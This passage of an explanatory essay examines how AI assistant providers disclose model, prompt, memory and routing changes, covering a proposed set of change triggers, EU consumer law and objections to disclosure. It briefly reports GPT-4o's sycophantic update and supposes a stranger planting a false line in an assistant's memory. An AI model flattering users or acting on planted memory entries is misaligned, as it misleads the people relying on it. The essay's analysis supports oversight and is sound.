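Six of the nine companies have terms that could discourage people from testing their models. Cohere explicitly prohibits using its service for benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic used a clause of this kind to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and Anthropic's concerns included benchmarking, according to press reports at the time.

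That dispute was between competitors, so it gives Ruth little reason to worry about asking her assistant ten questions twice. People who might test assistants on her behalf have more reason to worry, especially if they publish rankings or sell audits. A company can also disclose a lot and still restrict testing. The chatbot questions didn't apply to Cohere, which scored 62.9% of the remaining points, slightly more than OpenAI.

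Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour, which would protect people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to explain their methods, notify the provider and have no commercial aim. That last condition could exclude a business that audits assistants for paying customers like Ruth.

### Three triggers and two real changes

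Rules on AI often require new documents after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining one. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three more specific triggers.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
| Behaviour | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts change by more than a set amount | Update the documentation |
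| Component | A change to a part such as the system prompt, filters, routing, tools or reasoning budget | Log and disclose the change within a fixed time |

On 16 April 2026, Anthropic added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. That change would have set off the component trigger immediately, although the company's tests had found no harm. Anyone who noticed a decline that week would have known that both the model and its instructions had changed. The capability trigger probably wouldn't have gone off, since even the later, broader test found a drop of only 3%. The behaviour trigger might have gone off, because shorter replies are easy to measure, but the proposal doesn't specify the threshold.

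A lower default for reasoning effort would also set off the component trigger, because reasoning budgets are on the list. This would have helped Claude Code users little, since Anthropic had announced the change and most of them kept the lower setting anyway. It would have helped ChatGPT users more. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI deliberately reduced reasoning time for "Standard" and "Light" and accidentally shortened "Extended". It cut "Standard" again on 3 February and disclosed all of these changes on 4 February. With a one-week deadline, users would have learned of the deliberate January cuts by 17 January.

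A company can't log a change it doesn't know it has made, so only regular tests of the assistant's behaviour could have revealed the accidental cut. This is a good reason to have the behaviour trigger as well.

The component list includes retrieval systems, but for an assistant like Ruth's it also needs to cover memory, compaction and how the harness handles old reasoning, which is where Claude Code's caching bug arose. No trigger would have applied when her peanut rule turned into a preference, because the provider hadn't changed anything.

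### What assistants show their users now

The model name on Ruth's screen may not show which model she is using or whether it has changed. When ChatGPT moved to GPT-6 on 7 October 2026, the name covered three models. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, most paying customers got GPT-6 Sol, people on the Free and Go plans got GPT-6 Luna, and the "Pro" reasoning option used GPT-6 Astra. Nine days later, OpenAI made GPT-6 Pro faster, changed how it used tools and let it split work among several agents, all under the same name.

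The model behind a menu label can also change. According to Google's release notes, Gemini's "Thinking" option selected Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash a month later. Google still recommended 3 Pro for advanced mathematics and coding, but had moved it to a new option called "Pro". Someone who kept choosing "Thinking" would have got a different model. More recent labels, such as "3.6 Flash", include a version number, but that doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. Google updated 2.5 Flash in September 2025 without changing its name.

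Both companies publish these changes with dates, but list them among many other updates. OpenAI's log has sixteen entries for 29 September 2026 alone, on subjects from meeting notes to subscription prices. If Ruth wanted to know why her letters had got worse, she would have to find the few entries about models and work out which applied to her plan.

Some providers also publish system prompts. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that, for current models, the company publishes one version of Claude's core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Chats with web search on use other versions, which it doesn't publish. If Ruth's assistant were Claude, it would have been using an unpublished prompt when it searched for snacks.

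Users can see more of an assistant's memory. ChatGPT has a memory summary and an older format that lists memories one by one, and OpenAI lets some users switch between them. The list would be better for Ruth's monthly check because she could compare it line by line with an earlier copy. Some plans also include a version history for saved memories, which might show her an earlier wording even if she hadn't kept a copy. Microsoft says Microsoft 365 Copilot also lets people view, edit and delete memories.

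Claude lists what it remembers by topic, and users can edit or delete each topic. But Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* states that Claude doesn't save sensitive topics, including health, by default, so it might never have stored the peanut allergy. Claude shows a notice the first time it leaves something out for this reason. A user who dismissed that notice months ago could easily assume that a later health note had been saved.

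If Ruth allowed Claude to remember sensitive topics, she would get a notice each time it saved one, but the help page describes no such notice for ordinary topics. If a stranger planted a line about a favourite snack brand, it would presumably count as ordinary, so it could enter memory with less warning than a true note about her son's allergy.

All three assistants give some sign when they use personal information. ChatGPT may list sources under an answer, and Claude links to the past chats it refers to. Gemini can show the label "Your saved info" (Google, *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*) or "Previous chats" (Google, *Find & manage your recent chats in Gemini Apps*). Google warns that both labels sometimes appear by mistake.

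A label under a snack recommendation could prompt Ruth to check her saved notes for a planted one. Labels are less helpful when the assistant has failed to use a note. If it didn't use the peanut rule for an order, the only sign might be a missing label, which is easy to overlook.

Google has a more useful feature for that problem. When it introduced Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a person's other Google apps, it included an option called "Try without personalization", which it describes as a way to regenerate an answer without the personal information. Ruth could use a button like this to see whether her assistant still approved of the loan without six months of notes about her kitchen. She would need to try it several times. At launch, Google offered the feature only to adult subscribers in the United States.

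### What European law requires

Consumers in the European Union have a legal right to be told about some changes. Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) covers digital services supplied over a period of time, as an AI assistant is. A company may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service up to the required standard only if the contract allows them and gives a valid reason, the customer pays nothing extra, and the company informs the customer clearly.

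If the change does more than minor harm to the customer's access to the service or use of it, the company must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the customer can keep, such as an email. The notice must explain what will change, when, and what the customer can do about it. The customer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right to cancel doesn't apply if the company lets customers keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still meets the required standard.

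These rules would help Ruth most with an announced change that clearly took something away, such as the retirement of a model she relied on. A lower reasoning default is harder to classify, because Article 19 doesn't define "minor" and the company makes the first judgement. If its tests show slightly worse results, it can conclude that the harm is minor and skip the advance notice, though it would still have to tell customers about the change. When OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, it thought the update was an improvement, so it would have seen no harm to warn anyone about.

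Article 19 covers changes a company decides to make, so it fits accidental faults poorly. The directive has separate rules for a service that falls short of the contract. The European Union wanted the rules on changes to be "fully harmonised", which generally stops member countries from adding stricter ones.

The EU's AI Act deals with general-purpose models rather than individual subscriptions. Abraham and Bucknall say it requires documentation, transparency and monitoring after release, and that a code of practice adds detail about documenting models and reporting updates. Most of this information goes to officials and other businesses. Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation up to date and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. They must also inform companies that build products on their models, but neither duty requires them to notify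 a user like Ruth.

The European Commission's guidelines use the amount of computing power as a rough test of whether a modification is substantial, but that test mainly applies to further training and wouldn't catch an edit to a system prompt.

### The case against telling users more

The most practical objection is that people would ignore the notices. Ruth won't read sixteen entries a day, and if her assistant interrupts her for every edited instruction, she will soon dismiss the one that matters. A provider could avoid this by keeping a complete log for researchers and journalists, and alerting users only to changes likely to affect what they do. Someone would then have to decide which changes those are, and providers have an incentive to call their own changes minor. Outsiders could use the complete log to challenge that decision.

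Security is a stronger reason to withhold some details. A precise description of a new filter could help people get around it, and the full text of a system prompt could help an attacker write instructions that the model will accept. Still, a provider can announce that it has changed a prompt and explain why without publishing the text, as OpenAI did in January 2026. It could delay announcing an urgent security fix until the fix was in place everywhere.

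Providers may also want to keep their routing rules and compression methods secret from competitors, since these affect how cheaply they can run a model. Yet Together AI already publishes the numerical precision it uses for hosted models such as gpt-oss-120b. Even with only a hash of the model's weights, users could tell that a model had changed, but not how. Outsiders don't have the weights of a closed model and can't compute the hash themselves, so they would have to trust the provider to report it honestly. Outside tests could still expose a provider that changed the model and kept the old hash.

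Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object to the cost, the greater exposure to audits and the loss of flexibility. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for reporting changes. The comparison supports disclosure better than approval in advance, because assistants change much faster and sometimes need fixing at once. When GPT-4o became sycophantic, OpenAI edited its system prompt late on a Sunday. Waiting for permission would have prolonged the harm, but OpenAI could have logged the edit within a few days without delaying it.

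Another problem with numerical thresholds for disclosure is that providers who know the test questions can keep the model's answers to those questions steady while other answers get worse. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the questions regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but acknowledge that this would only reduce the problem.

A single public log would also be hard to use because providers run experiments and release changes gradually. Two people can have different versions on the same day, and Ruth couldn't tell from a log which one she had. The harness could solve this by attaching a short code to each answer that identified the exact model, prompt and settings behind it. Updates are frequent enough that the code would almost certainly change over six months, so it would be most useful for recent problems. If her assistant answered both of the landlord's questions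 on Tuesday and only one on Thursday, and the code was the same, she could stop suspecting an update and consider whether her notes, the conversation or chance explained the difference.
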